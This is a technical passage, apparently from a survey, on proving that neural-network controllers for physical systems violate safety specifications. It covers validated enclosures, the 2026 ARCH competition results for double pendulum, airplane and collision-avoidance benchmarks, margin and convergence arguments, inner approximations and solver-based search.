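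The first column shows that a better description of the state does not help if the control is unrelated to the state. With a zonotope for the state and a new unknown for the control in every period, the radius after 30 periods is again 0.0946. Without the network's feedback, all the coefficients in the cart's equations of motion are positive, so deviations cannot cancel and the zonotope is no narrower than the box.

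None of the three methods had to approximate a ReLU in this calculation. The network's kinks are at x = 0, which the cart crosses between two readings on its way left. The central run is at 0.049 at the 15th reading after the start and at −0.054 at the 16th. Even the widest enclosure excludes zero at both readings, and the network receives no input between them.

At the 15th reading, runs from the full initial set have positions between about −0.007 and 0.101, so each neuron's input range contains its kink. The formula gives μ ≈ 0.0034 for each neuron. When the output layer subtracts one neuron from the other, the linear parts combine to exactly −x, but the error terms have different unknowns and do not cancel. The computed control is therefore −x ± 0.007, although the network outputs exactly −x.

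For a single starting state such as (1, 0), the initial enclosure has no width, so only rounding errors can grow. Errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ remain negligible after 30 periods of re-boxing, so even this crudest method would certify that run. Re-boxing is less accurate over longer runs. Over 100 periods, it multiplies a radius by about 11,000, while the cart's true swings grow by only 28 percent.

### Controllers that choose from a list

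Some networks score each of several fixed commands, and the controller applies the one with the best score. In ACAS Xu, the lowest score is best, and the commands are five turn rates between −3 and 3 degrees per second. An enclosure of the scores determines the command if it guarantees that the same command scores best for every state in the set.

If the analysis compares only the ranges of the scores, it can fail to determine the network's choice even when only one choice is possible. Suppose two scores are 0.50 + 0.04ζ and 0.53 + 0.04ζ. Their ranges, [0.46, 0.54] and [0.49, 0.57], overlap, but the second score is always exactly 0.03 higher. The analysis should therefore enclose the difference between the scores, so that the shared unknowns cancel.

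Once the choice of command is settled, the control input is a known number. The network's approximation errors do not carry over into the plant analysis, which can treat the control as a constant without losing precision. In this respect, a controller with fixed commands is easier to enclose than one with a continuous output.

If the scores allow several commands, the run must branch. Clavière and colleagues pair each state box with one command and continue with a separate pair for each possible command. The branches can use different networks, because the previous command determines which of the ACAS Xu networks runs next. With five commands and one reading per second, 20 seconds could produce up to 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues therefore keep at most five branches. When there are more, they replace the two closest boxes that have the same command with the smallest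 box that contains both.

Branching makes a refutation harder because the true run follows only one branch, and the analysis can't determine which. A certificate must prove a violation on every branch that remains possible, although the violations may happen at different times. For instance, if turning left and turning right both end in a collision, the violation is proved whichever way the controller turns. Merging boxes can make the proof fail, because the merged box can include safe states that neither original box contained.

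Avoiding the branch is often easier. A more accurate integrator or a smaller set of initial states shrinks the score ranges and may leave only one possible choice. If the true run passes through an exact tie at a reading, greater accuracy won't separate the scores. But a refutation can use any initial state that leads to a violation, and a nearby one may lead to nearly the same violation without the tie.

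## Violations proved in the yearly tool competition

The ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) runs a yearly competition in which research groups apply their tools to shared benchmarks. Its neural-network category began in 2019 and is separate from the falsification category, where tools only run tests. For the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. Some of the violations they list are proved by enclosures.

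The organisers call the competition friendly and do not rank the tools. All the tools run on the same 64-core server, so their run times are roughly comparable, although the times exclude the tuning that the groups do beforehand for each benchmark. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, and each tool's results table lists these in separate rows.

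### How each tool reaches "falsified"

CORA first simulates the system from random initial states. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis to enclose it, because "simulations are not sound", as its developers put it. If no run violates the specification, CORA tries to prove that the system is safe. This procedure is fully automatic for most of the benchmarks.

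JuliaReach computes an enclosed run from the start, but its description doesn't mention a search for a suitable initial state, so the user presumably picks one. This works when a suitable state can be guessed from the specification. For both violations JuliaReach reports in systems with differential equations, the run starts from the corner of the initial set where every coordinate has its highest value.

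CROWN-Reach's falsifier samples initial states and simulates from them. Its developers do not describe enclosing the violating run. The fourth tool, immrax, encloses all runs at once and has no separate falsification procedure.

The four results tables for 2026 contain 20 "falsified" entries, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Tool | Benchmark | Entries | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
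| CORA | double pendulum, airplane | 2 | enclosed run |
| JuliaReach | double pendulum, airplane | 2 | enclosed run |
| CROWN-Reach | double pendulum, airplane | 2 | ordinary run |
| CORA | aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | custom discrete-time algorithm |
| JuliaReach | aircraft collision avoidance | 2 | custom discrete-time algorithm |
| CROWN-Reach | aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | random simulation |
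| immrax | single pendulum | 1 | ordinary run, without the sample-and-hold |
| immrax | attitude control | 1 | table and text disagree |

Only four entries are clearly enclosed runs of a differential equation, and they involve just two controllers. These four are full proofs only if the software also rounds outward, a question raised for both tools in an earlier section. The "reachable set" label on CROWN-Reach's plot of the airplane violation is weak evidence of an enclosure, because its collision-avoidance plots have the same label even though their caption describes the violating runs as simulation trajectories.

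For the double pendulum and the airplane, CROWN-Reach reached the same verdict with ordinary simulation runs as CORA and JuliaReach did with enclosures. Without those enclosures, a reader could not tell that CROWN-Reach's falsifier had raised no false alarm in these two cases.

### The double pendulum

The double pendulum has two links of length 0.5, joined end to end, with a mass of 0.5 at the end of each. The network sets a torque for each link, T₁ and T₂, every 0.02 seconds. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the links' angles from upright, in radians. With the benchmark's gravity of 1 and no friction, the equations of motion are

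2θ₁″ + θ₂″ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) = θ₂′² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) + 4 sin θ₁ + 8T₁,
θ₁″ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ₂″ = −θ₁′² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) + 2 sin θ₂ + 8T₂.

The two angles and the two angular velocities all start between 1 and 1.3. The specification for the benchmark's "more robust" controller is that all four stay within [−1.5, 1.5] for 0.4 seconds, or 20 control periods.

JuliaReach starts from (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), the state in the initial set where both links lean farthest and fall outward fastest. It finds a violation within 18 periods (0.36 seconds) and stops there. The whole analysis takes 0.4 seconds of computing time. CROWN-Reach simulates a violating run from the same state in 1.2 seconds. CORA takes 5.6 seconds to find a violating run and enclose it, but Sasaki and colleagues do not report the run's starting state.

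At this corner the two angles are equal, so the sine of their difference is 0 and the cosine is 1. Without any torque, θ₁″ would be 2 sin 1.3, about 1.93, and the first link's velocity would pass 1.5 after about a tenth of a second. The network therefore has to brake hard, but not so hard that the links swing back faster than 1.5 in the other direction.

The controller probably brakes too hard. The report doesn't name the coordinate that breaks its limit, but CORA and JuliaReach both plot the two angular velocities, and CORA's axis for the first link extends to −2. A violation as late as 0.36 seconds would also fit excessive braking better than a failure to brake.

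A better controller could have met the specification from this state, so the violation is due to this network. If both links had a constant acceleration of −5.5 radians per second squared, their angles would peak at about 1.45 and their velocities would be −0.9 after 0.4 seconds, all within the limits. A controller could produce this motion almost exactly, because each link has its own torque and the benchmark sets no limit on either.

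### Proving the other pendulum controller safe

The benchmark has a second controller, called "less robust", which passes its own test. It updates the torques every 0.05 seconds and has to keep all four coordinates within [−1.7, 2] for a full second. Because the two controllers' specifications differ, it is misleading to read the names as a ranking, and the pass doesn't show that the "less robust" controller would do better than the "more robust" one at the same task.

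JuliaReach needed 825 seconds to prove safety, about 2,100 times as long as it needed to prove the violation. For the safety proof, it divided the initial set into 72 boxes. Each box took about 11.5 seconds on average, 29 times as long as the single violating run, although both analyses cover about 20 control periods.

Part of this remaining factor comes from the settings. JuliaReach used a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and a Taylor series of order 5 in time to prove safety, but a tolerance of 10⁻² and order 3 were enough to prove the violation. Coarser settings widen the enclosure, but the proof of violation remains valid as long as the enclosure at the moment of violation lies entirely outside the safe set.

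CROWN-Reach also proved the "less robust" controller safe, using 225 pieces and taking 67 seconds. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, about the time it needed to refute the other controller. Since two other tools proved the controller safe, CORA's enclosure must have been too loose.

In the rest of the 2026 results, the slowest proof of safety also took much longer than the slowest refutation. No refutation took longer than 7 seconds, whereas CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to verify a quadrotor controller, after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. But refutation isn't always faster. CROWN-Reach verified the single pendulum in 0.6 seconds, about a tenth of the time it took to refute the airplane controller. The time needed to prove safety depends on how finely the tool has to divide the initial set. A refutation needs only one run, however large that set is, but the tool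 may have to search for it.

### The airplane

The airplane model has 12 state variables: three each for position, velocity, angle and rotation rate. The network reads all of them every 0.1 seconds and sets three forces and three turning moments. The airplane starts at the origin without rotating, with each velocity component and each angle between 0 and 1. For 2 seconds, its sideways position and all three angles must stay within [−1, 1].

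JuliaReach again starts from the top corner, where all three velocity components and all three angles are 1. The sideways position leaves its range within seven periods, or 0.7 seconds. The analysis takes JuliaReach 1.9 seconds, while CORA takes 6.8 seconds and CROWN-Reach 6.1 seconds to find a violation.

At this corner the angles are already at their upper limit of 1. A tool that reported a violation whenever an enclosure extended partly outside the safe set could raise a false alarm at time 0, because any widening of the angles' enclosure would push it past that limit. The sideways position avoids this problem because it starts at 0 and moves clearly past its own limit.

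A short calculation shows that the network contributes to the failure. The benchmark's equations convert the airplane's velocity from its own axes to fixed ones:

s_y′ = sin ψ (v_x cos θ + sin θ (v_y sin φ + v_z cos φ)) + cos ψ (v_y cos φ − v_z sin φ),

where s_y is the sideways position, φ, θ and ψ are the roll, pitch and yaw angles, and v_x, v_y and v_z are the velocity components along the airplane's own axes. When all six of these are 1, the sideways speed is about 1.27.

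Gravity acts only vertically in this model, and the mass is 1, so the sideways acceleration equals the sideways part of the force the network applies. Without that sideways force, the airplane would drift at a constant 1.27. It would be at 0.89 after seven periods (0.7 seconds), still inside the limit, and would cross the limit at about 0.79 seconds. It actually crosses by 0.7 seconds, so on balance the network's forces push it further in the direction it is already drifting.

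A steady force of 0.85 against the drift would have stopped the airplane at about 0.95. As with the double pendulum, a controller could have met the sideways limit from this starting state, but the network did not.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance benchmark in which a pilot may choose between several accelerations, has no differential equation to enclose. Its state changes once a second according to

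h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a(k)/2,
v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k),

where h is the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own, v is one's own climb rate and a is the acceleration that the pilot chooses, all in feet and seconds. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and one's own aircraft is descending towards it. Nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, choose the next advisory. After each of the first ten steps, h must be above 100 or below −100.

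The tools treat four initial climb rates separately, with a pilot who always makes either the middle choice or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest together. JuliaReach handles only the middle choice. The tools that report on a case all agree:

| Initial climb rate | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
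| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

A run in this benchmark has no integration error. The remaining risk is that rounding changes which advisory a network scores highest, so a proof has to show that the choice is certain at each step. The description of CROWN-Reach includes such a check for when the tool bounds the networks' outputs, but the tool finds its violations by random simulation. CORA and JuliaReach each use a custom algorithm, and Sasaki and colleagues do not explain whether these algorithms enclose the violating runs. CORA's published plots for the fastest descent, −28.5, show only simulations.

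For the two fastest descents, however, a proof does not need the networks at all. After two steps,

h(2) = h(0) − 2v(0) − 1.5a(0) − 0.5a(1).

No advisory allows an acceleration above a third of gravity, or 10.73 feet per second squared, in either direction, so the last two terms together can change h(2) by at most 21.47 feet. With a climb rate of −28.5, h(2) is between −133 + 57 − 21.47 = −97.47 and −129 + 57 + 21.47 = −50.53, so it is in the forbidden range for every initial altitude. With a climb rate of −25.5 and h(0) = −129, h(2) is between −99.47 and −56.53, which is also in the forbidden range.

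Every controller that issues these advisories therefore violates the specification at those climb rates, whatever the pilot does, so the four "falsified" verdicts in the last two rows of the table are not evidence that the networks are badly trained.

The verdict for −22.5 with the worst choices is different, because it depends on what the networks advise. Suppose h(0) = −129 and the networks tell the pilot to climb at every step, with an advisory that permits a quarter, seven twenty-fourths or a third of gravity. If the pilot picks the same one each time, h develops as follows:

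| Acceleration | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of gravity | −110.5 | −100.1 | −97.7 |
| 7/24 of gravity | −111.2 | −102.8 | −103.8 |
| 1/3 of gravity | −111.9 | −105.5 | −109.8 |

Only the gentlest climb breaks the limit, by 2.3 feet in the third second. This agrees with the tools' results, which were "verified" for the middle choice and "falsified" for the worst. The benchmark also includes stronger advisories, for which the only permitted acceleration is a third of gravity. Issuing one of these immediately would have avoided the violation.

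From h(0) = −133, the gentlest climb reaches only −101.7, which is safe, so an enclosure of all the runs would be inconclusive after 3 seconds.

A violation here is also less serious than the benchmark's name suggests. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be close both vertically and horizontally. They start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, and the specification covers only the first 10 seconds, so none of these violations is a near collision in itself.

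### Earlier editions

Validated runs were part of the competition by 2022 at the latest. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) describes JuliaReach as choosing an initial point and then using set-based analysis, because "non-validated simulations may yield wrong results". The description of CORA, which first took part that year, mentions no such check. The procedure of simulating first and then enclosing the violating run appears a year later, in the tool descriptions in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023).

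Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that when the category started in 2019, the three participating tools verified on average fewer than two of the five benchmarks. The organisers changed three specifications and added two benchmarks for 2024, so that year's results are not directly comparable with those of earlier years.

JuliaReach refuted the single pendulum's specification in 2021. The benchmark later changed, and in 2024 JuliaReach verified what its developers call the "new specification".

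From 2024 to 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each reported exactly the same set of violations. The main change in their other verdicts was that CORA went from "unknown" to "verified" on a navigation controller in 2025. The run times in seconds for the double pendulum and the airplane varied more:

| Violation | Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
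| Double pendulum | CORA | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Airplane | JuliaReach | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Airplane | CORA | 10.7 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Airplane | CROWN-Reach | 6.6 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries for 2026, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. The rewrite cut the proof time for the "less robust" pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14. CORA's times for the airplane vary by a factor of four, perhaps partly because its search for a violating run is random. A difference of a few seconds between tools is therefore weak evidence that one is faster.

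Two other tools refuted the airplane's specification in earlier years. NNV, which took part until 2025, computed reachable sets from a smaller initial region instead of a single state. This took 36 seconds, according to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). If one of these sets lies wholly outside the safe set, every state in the smaller region leads to a violation, but the report does not give the region's size.

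GoTube, which took part in 2024, builds a tube meant to contain all the runs with a chosen statistical confidence, 90 percent in the competition. For the airplane, GoTube stopped after the first time step because the tube already violated the specification. But the initial set includes angles of exactly 1, so the tube can extend outside the safe set immediately even if no run leaves it. GoTube's entry for the "more robust" pendulum controller also carries the note "tube". Both verdicts agree with the enclosed runs of CORA and JuliaReach, but a tube that only partly leaves the safe set would not prove a violation.

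### The attitude-control discrepancy

The published evidence does not support counting the "falsified" entry for the attitude-control benchmark as a violation. In this benchmark, a rotating rigid body must avoid an unsafe set for 3 seconds. In the 2026 results, immrax's table lists the benchmark as falsified after 0.9 seconds, but according to the accompanying text, immrax was "able to verify the benchmark". CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify it.

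The same contradiction was already present in 2025, with "falsified" in the table and "verify" in the text. In their discussion that year, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that immrax had found counterexamples for both attitude control and the single pendulum. They attributed the difference from the other tools to immrax treating the network as acting continuously. Sasaki and colleagues repeat that explanation in 2026 without resolving the conflict with the text.

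The explanation is possible, since the two kinds of loop are different systems. For the single pendulum, immrax's developers plot a run that starts at the upper corner of the initial set and misses the safe range, but for attitude control they publish only a reachable set. The benchmark's description is also confusing, because it requires the body to avoid the unsafe set and then states that the aim is to show that this "does not hold".

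An initial state and an enclosure that lies inside the unsafe set would prove that immrax's version of the loop violates the specification, but neither report includes them.

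## When a certificate can be produced, and other proofs of violation

Only four of the "falsified" entries in the 2026 competition are clearly enclosed runs of a differential equation. Whether a tool can enclose a violating run tightly enough to prove the violation depends on how far the run goes outside the safe set and how much the enclosure widens on the way there.

### The margin condition

Let p be the true state at the moment of violation and δ its violation margin, so that every safe state is at least δ away from p. Let E be an enclosure that contains p. If the diameter of E, the largest distance between any two of its points, is less than δ, then every state in E is less than δ away from p. E therefore contains no safe states, and the specification is false. The margin and the diameter must use the same measure of distance. For boxes, the simplest choice is the largest difference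 in any coordinate, which makes the diameter equal to the length of the longest side.

The cart that starts at rest from x = 1 has a margin of 0.0203 at 3 seconds, so any enclosure narrower than that proves the violation. A wider enclosure can also prove it if it lies entirely in the unsafe region. For example, the interval [−1.2, −1.051] is about seven times as wide as the margin but contains only unsafe positions.

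Nobody knows the exact margin beforehand, because it depends on the true state. An ordinary simulation gives an estimate, which the engineer can use to judge roughly how accurate the enclosure has to be and which moment to check. At 3.1 seconds, for instance, the cart's margin is 0.0305, which is 50% larger.

### Why a positive margin is enough

Any violation with a positive margin, however small, has a certificate under three assumptions. The plant's equation must be known and Lipschitz continuous. The network must be a continuous function, as ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent networks are. The method must be convergent, meaning that its output enclosures become as narrow as desired if the input is narrow enough and the precision high enough. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013) define convergence formally in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*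 and note that interval arithmetic with adjustable precision is convergent for formulas built from sums, products, exponentials and trigonometric functions.

Suppose the violation happens at reading K with margin δ. Convergence guarantees some width w such that, if the enclosure at reading K − 1 is narrower than w, the next one is narrower than δ. The same reasoning gives a required width at reading K − 2, and so on back to the start. A single starting state has no width apart from rounding, which extra digits can reduce below the width required there. Since there are only K periods, one finite precision setting is high enough for all of them.

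The program doesn't need any of these widths as input. It runs the loop and checks the enclosure. If the check fails, it doubles the precision and runs the loop again. If the violation falls between two readings, the last integration step ends early.

In principle, a program can also find the starting state this way. The state at time t depends continuously on the initial state, so if one starting state leads to a violation with a positive margin, starting states close enough to it also lead to violations. If the initial set is a box, a fine enough grid contains at least one of these states. A program that tries ever finer grids of starting states and times, at ever higher precision, will therefore eventually certify a violation if one with a positive margin exists.

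Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, show convergence for the simplest integrator, forward Euler. Alongside the simulation they keep a bound ε on its error, which they update at every step of length h:

ε → (1 + hℓ)ε + (ℓm/2)h².

Here m bounds the size of f and ℓ bounds its derivatives. The first term is the old error after it has grown, and the second is the error added by the current step. Summed over the steps in a time T, the error is at most (mh/2)(exp(ℓT) − 1), which shrinks in proportion to h.

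For the cart, m = 1.1 and ℓ = 1 are valid bounds. The force depends on the position at an earlier reading, but the error at that reading was no larger than the current bound, so the formula still holds. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the error bound at 3 seconds is 0.103 in either direction, which is too large to prove a violation with a margin of 0.0203. With steps of half a millisecond, the bound is 0.0052, so the enclosure is about 0.0105 wide. Even Euler's method, which raised a false alarm earlier, can therefore prove this violation in 6,000 steps.

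### Robust cases and decidability

This seems to conflict with the earlier point that no algorithm can answer every safety question correctly. The two are compatible because the algorithm is allowed to run forever in some cases. Ratschan (2017), in *Foundations of the Automatic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls an algorithm a quasi-decision procedure if it terminates with a correct answer in every robust case. A case is robust if small changes to the system don't change whether it is safe. (The word describes the whole problem here, not the score of a single run.)

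Ratschan's results concern hybrid systems, which combine differential equations with discrete jumps, as a sample-and-hold loop does. A quasi-decision procedure for such a loop could alternate between searching for a certificate of violation and dividing the initial set into smaller and smaller boxes, enclosing all the runs from each. The search succeeds if some run leaves the safe set by a positive margin, and the division succeeds if every run stays inside by a positive margin. The procedure may run forever if the worst run only just touches the boundary.

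The idea is older than neural-network verification. *Analysis of hybrid systems* (1999) presents a method for linear and polynomial hybrid systems, which can fail only where safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that, in their logic, every true claim that a system can reach some state has a formal proof, even if the claim sets no time limit. Such claims must use strict inequalities, such as x < −1.05. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that a search through all proofs also eventually proves or refutes any robust safety claim about polynomial differential equations. The last two results are for polynomial equations, so they don't directly cover a pendulum, whose equation contains a sine.

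Robustness can depend on how a problem is written. Franek and colleagues consider the claim that x − 1 = 0 for some x between 0 and 2, which is robust because the graph still crosses zero if the function changes slightly. If the same equation appears twice, joined by "and", the claim is no longer robust, because small changes could affect the two copies differently. A clumsy encoding can therefore make the procedure run forever on a case it could otherwise solve.

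None of these theorems guarantees an answer within a practical time. Franek and colleagues designed their procedure only for the proof and do not claim it is efficient.

### How fast the enclosure widens

A simple recursion gives a better idea of the cost. Suppose each control period multiplies the diameter d of the enclosure by at most L and adds at most e, which covers the integrator's remainder, the network's approximation error and rounding. Then

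d₁ ≤ L d₀ + e,
d₂ ≤ L² d₀ + L e + e,

and after K periods, summing the geometric series gives

d_K ≤ L^K d₀ + e (L^K − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the last term is Ke. The first term is the initial diameter after it has grown, and it is zero if the run starts from a single exact state.

For the cart with re-boxing at every period, L is 1.10, because the velocity's new radius is at most (0.1 + 1) times the larger of the two old radii. After 30 periods the factor (L^K − 1)/(L − 1) is about 164, so each period can add as much as 0.00012 before the enclosure is as wide as the margin of 0.0203. An integrator with a remainder of a few millionths is easily accurate enough, and rounding error is too small to matter.

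A loop that doubles differences in every period is very different. The table shows the width that rounding alone produces if it adds 10⁻¹⁶ per period, which is about the limit of double precision for numbers near 1:

| L | Periods | Factor | Width from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 30 | 164 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.10 | 100 | 138,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.11 |

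With L = 2, each period loses one binary digit of accuracy. Double precision has 53, so only about three are left after 50 periods, and no integrator can certify a margin of 0.02 without more digits. For a final width of 10⁻¹⁰, the program would have to keep the error added in each period to about 10⁻²⁵. Arithmetic with that many digits is available, but the Taylor series also needs a higher order or shorter steps, because its remainder has to shrink along with the rounding error.

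The factor L depends on both the system and the method. The cart's true swings grow by only a quarter of a percent per period, and most of the 10 percent growth comes from the wrapping effect. Reducing L is therefore worth trying before adding digits, for instance by using a zonotope that represents the state and the control with the same unknowns.

### When certification fails

A failed attempt at a certificate is not evidence that the controller is safe. For the cart, for instance, re-boxing could not certify a starting box that a zonotope certified. What to try next depends on why the attempt failed.

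If the specification requires |x| to stay strictly below the limit, a grazing run, which touches the limit exactly, violates the specification with a margin of zero. Any enclosure that extends even slightly towards the safe side then includes safe states, whatever the precision. Franek and colleagues give the similar example of sin x = 1, which has a solution between 1 and 2 but has none once the 1 on the right-hand side increases at all. The usual remedy is to look for a neighbouring start, a different disturbance or a later moment with a positive margin. Exact arithmetic occasionally helps, although most plants have no formula like the cart's. The cart turns around at position x + v²/(2x), where x and v are its position and velocity at the previous reading, so a run from a rational start turns at a rational number that a computer can compare with the limit exactly.

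**Long horizons and unstable plants.** The factor L^K makes a late violation harder to certify, so the earliest moment with a reasonable margin is often a better choice than the one with the largest margin. In a chaotic plant, small differences keep growing throughout the run. In the standard Lorenz system they grow about 2.5-fold per time unit, so a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches the size of the state after about 40 units. After that, an ordinary simulation can be far from the true run with the same starting state. A verified simulation with more digits may then show that the true run never leaves the safe set, in which case the candidate was a false alarm and the search has to find another.

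**Runs near a decision boundary.** A controller that picks the best-scoring command from a list is discontinuous, so the convergence argument doesn't apply directly. It still works if the true run has no exact tie at any reading, because the smallest gap between the best score and the runner-up is then positive and a narrow enough enclosure determines every choice. If there is a tie, the earlier remedies of moving the start slightly or proving a violation on every branch apply. Exact ties have little physical meaning. Abou El Wafa and Platzer point out that a controller can't verify that a real-valued quantity is exactly zero, because it would have to check infinitely many decimal places.

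**Rare violating starts.** Verified simulation can certify a violating run only after someone has found it. The airplane benchmark has six initial coordinates that can each vary between 0 and 1. If the only violating starts were in a corner with sides of 0.1, random sampling would need about a million runs on average to hit it. Guided searches such as NExG, which corrects the starting state after each miss, can need far fewer runs.

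The correction is exact when the closed loop is linear, as it is for the cart. From rest at x = 0.9, the cart is at −0.963 after 3 seconds. Each unit added to the starting position changes the position at 3 seconds by −1.0703 units, so to reach −1.06 the cart has to start 0.0904 further out. The corrected start of 0.9904 breaks the limit at the first attempt. Nonlinear loops usually need several corrections. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) tests a similar method on a quadrotor with a neural-network controller. The average distance from the target was between 0.014 and 1.09 after one correction, depending on the target, and between 0.004 and 0.04 after five.

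Splitting the initial set can also narrow the search, because a tool can discard every piece that it proves safe.

Without the plant's equations, a simulator has nothing to integrate, so testing is the only option. Cameras cause a similar problem because nobody can write a formula for the image a camera will record in a given state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) replaces the camera and the software that interprets its images with a simple model, in which the controller receives the true state plus an error of bounded size. It then computes how close to failure the worst combination of errors and disturbances can push the system.

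This requires minimising an expression over all possible errors and disturbances at every state. For simple controllers, Lin and colleagues can do this exactly, and the analysis also gives the worst error signal as a counterexample. For a neural-network controller on a rover, they can only compute a lower bound, which can prove safety but not a violation.

Lin and colleagues note that they can always make the error bound large enough to cover every error that occurs in use, though this makes the analysis more cautious. A larger bound is harmless in a proof of safety, but in a refutation the violation may depend on an error that the bound allows and the real camera never makes.

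### Inner approximations

Unlike an enclosure, an inner approximation contains only states that some run reaches. If any part of it is unsafe, the controller violates the specification. This proof doesn't require picking a candidate run first.

Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, describe a tool that computes both kinds of set for loops with neural networks. Its inner approximations come from a generalised mean-value theorem. In the one-variable case, suppose a function g has slope at least m > 0 throughout the interval [c − r, c + r]. Then g(c + r) ≥ g(c) + mr and g(c − r) ≤ g(c) − mr. Since g is continuous, it takes every value from g(c) − mr to g(c) + mr.

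Let the cart start at rest from anywhere in [0.9, 1]. From the middle, 0.95, it is at −1.0168 after 3 seconds. Suppose a program knows only that the slope of the final position with respect to the starting position is between −1.12 and −1.02. The gentler slope gives a range that the runs are certain to cover, and the steeper one gives a range that they cannot leave:

- inner approximation: [−1.0678, −0.9658];
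- enclosure: [−1.0728, −0.9608].

Both intervals extend past the limit of −1.05, but only the inner approximation proves a violation, since the part of the enclosure beyond the limit could be surplus. The inner approximation proves this even though the program has followed only the run from the middle, which is safe.

This method has to bound the slopes over the whole initial set, so it overestimates just as any enclosure of all runs does. If the slope could be zero, the inner approximation in this example shrinks to a single point. RINO also needs differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The proof doesn't identify a violating start, although applying the method to smaller pieces of the initial set can locate one.

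When a requirement involves several coordinates, a separate range for each may not be enough to prove a violation. The position and the velocity may each be able to reach 1, but not necessarily in the same run. According to SLEBOK's *RINO*, a catalogue entry for the tool, RINO computes inner ranges for each coordinate and joint inner approximations in two or three dimensions. A range for one coordinate is enough to refute the airplane's sideways limit. The unsafe box in the attitude-control benchmark restricts six coordinates, which is more than RINO's joint sets cover.

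### Exact reachable sets

For some systems a tool can compute the reachable set exactly, with no surplus. Any overlap with the unsafe region is then a violation. NNV, one of the tools that refuted the airplane's specification in earlier competitions, uses star sets for this. A star set consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₚvₚ

whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient lies in [−1, 1].

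An affine map changes only the centre and the vectors. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the tool splits the set in two and adds one inequality to each part, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is linear on each part. The coefficients that give a final state also give the initial state it came from. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, then finds coefficients that give an unsafe state, if there are any. Johnson and colleagues add that NNV can construct the complete set of a network's counterexample inputs.

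For the cart at 3 seconds, this complete set is easy to write down. The position is −1.0703 x₀ + 0.1558 v₀, so the cart is beyond the limit exactly when

x₀ > 0.981 + 0.146 v₀.

This strip makes up about 19 percent of the initial set. A certificate from a single start proves only that the strip isn't empty.

The computed sets are exact only if the network uses ReLU activations and the plant's update from one reading to the next is affine. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA's enclosures, and overlap alone no longer proves a violation. The number of sets is also a problem, because they can split in every period. Kochdumper and colleagues report that early tools kept the number down by merging sets into convex hulls or boxes. A merged set can contain states that no run reaches, so its overlap doesn't prove a violation either. If the linear-programming solver uses ordinary floating-point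 arithmetic, its answer still needs to be checked, which can be done with a verified run from the starting state.

### Solver-based search

In discrete time, a run with a fixed number of steps can be written as a list of constraints: the initial state is allowed, each control input is the network's output, each new state follows from the last, and some state is unsafe. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any values it finds describe a violating run. If it proves that none exist, the system is safe for that number of steps.

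There are two common kinds of solver. SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combine logical reasoning about "and" and "or" with arithmetic. Mixed-integer programming solvers handle linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with output y whose input z lies in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the inequalities are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ b·u, y ≤ z − l(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

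The constraints force y = z if b = 1 and y = 0 if b = 0. This encoding is exact, but it needs a separate binary variable b for every neuron in every period. The unicycle benchmark, with 500 neurons and 50 readings, would need 25,000 of these variables, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with their number.

A solver's answer applies only to the update equations it received. Sasaki and colleagues state that the discrete-time versions of the competition's benchmarks come from forward Euler integration. For the cart with the relaxed limit of 1.1, a solver would correctly report that the Euler equations violate the limit, but this is the same false alarm as before. If the exact update is unavailable, the solver's starting state counts as a proof only after a verified simulation of the original equation from that state confirms the violation.

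### Why "delta-satisfiable" is not a proof

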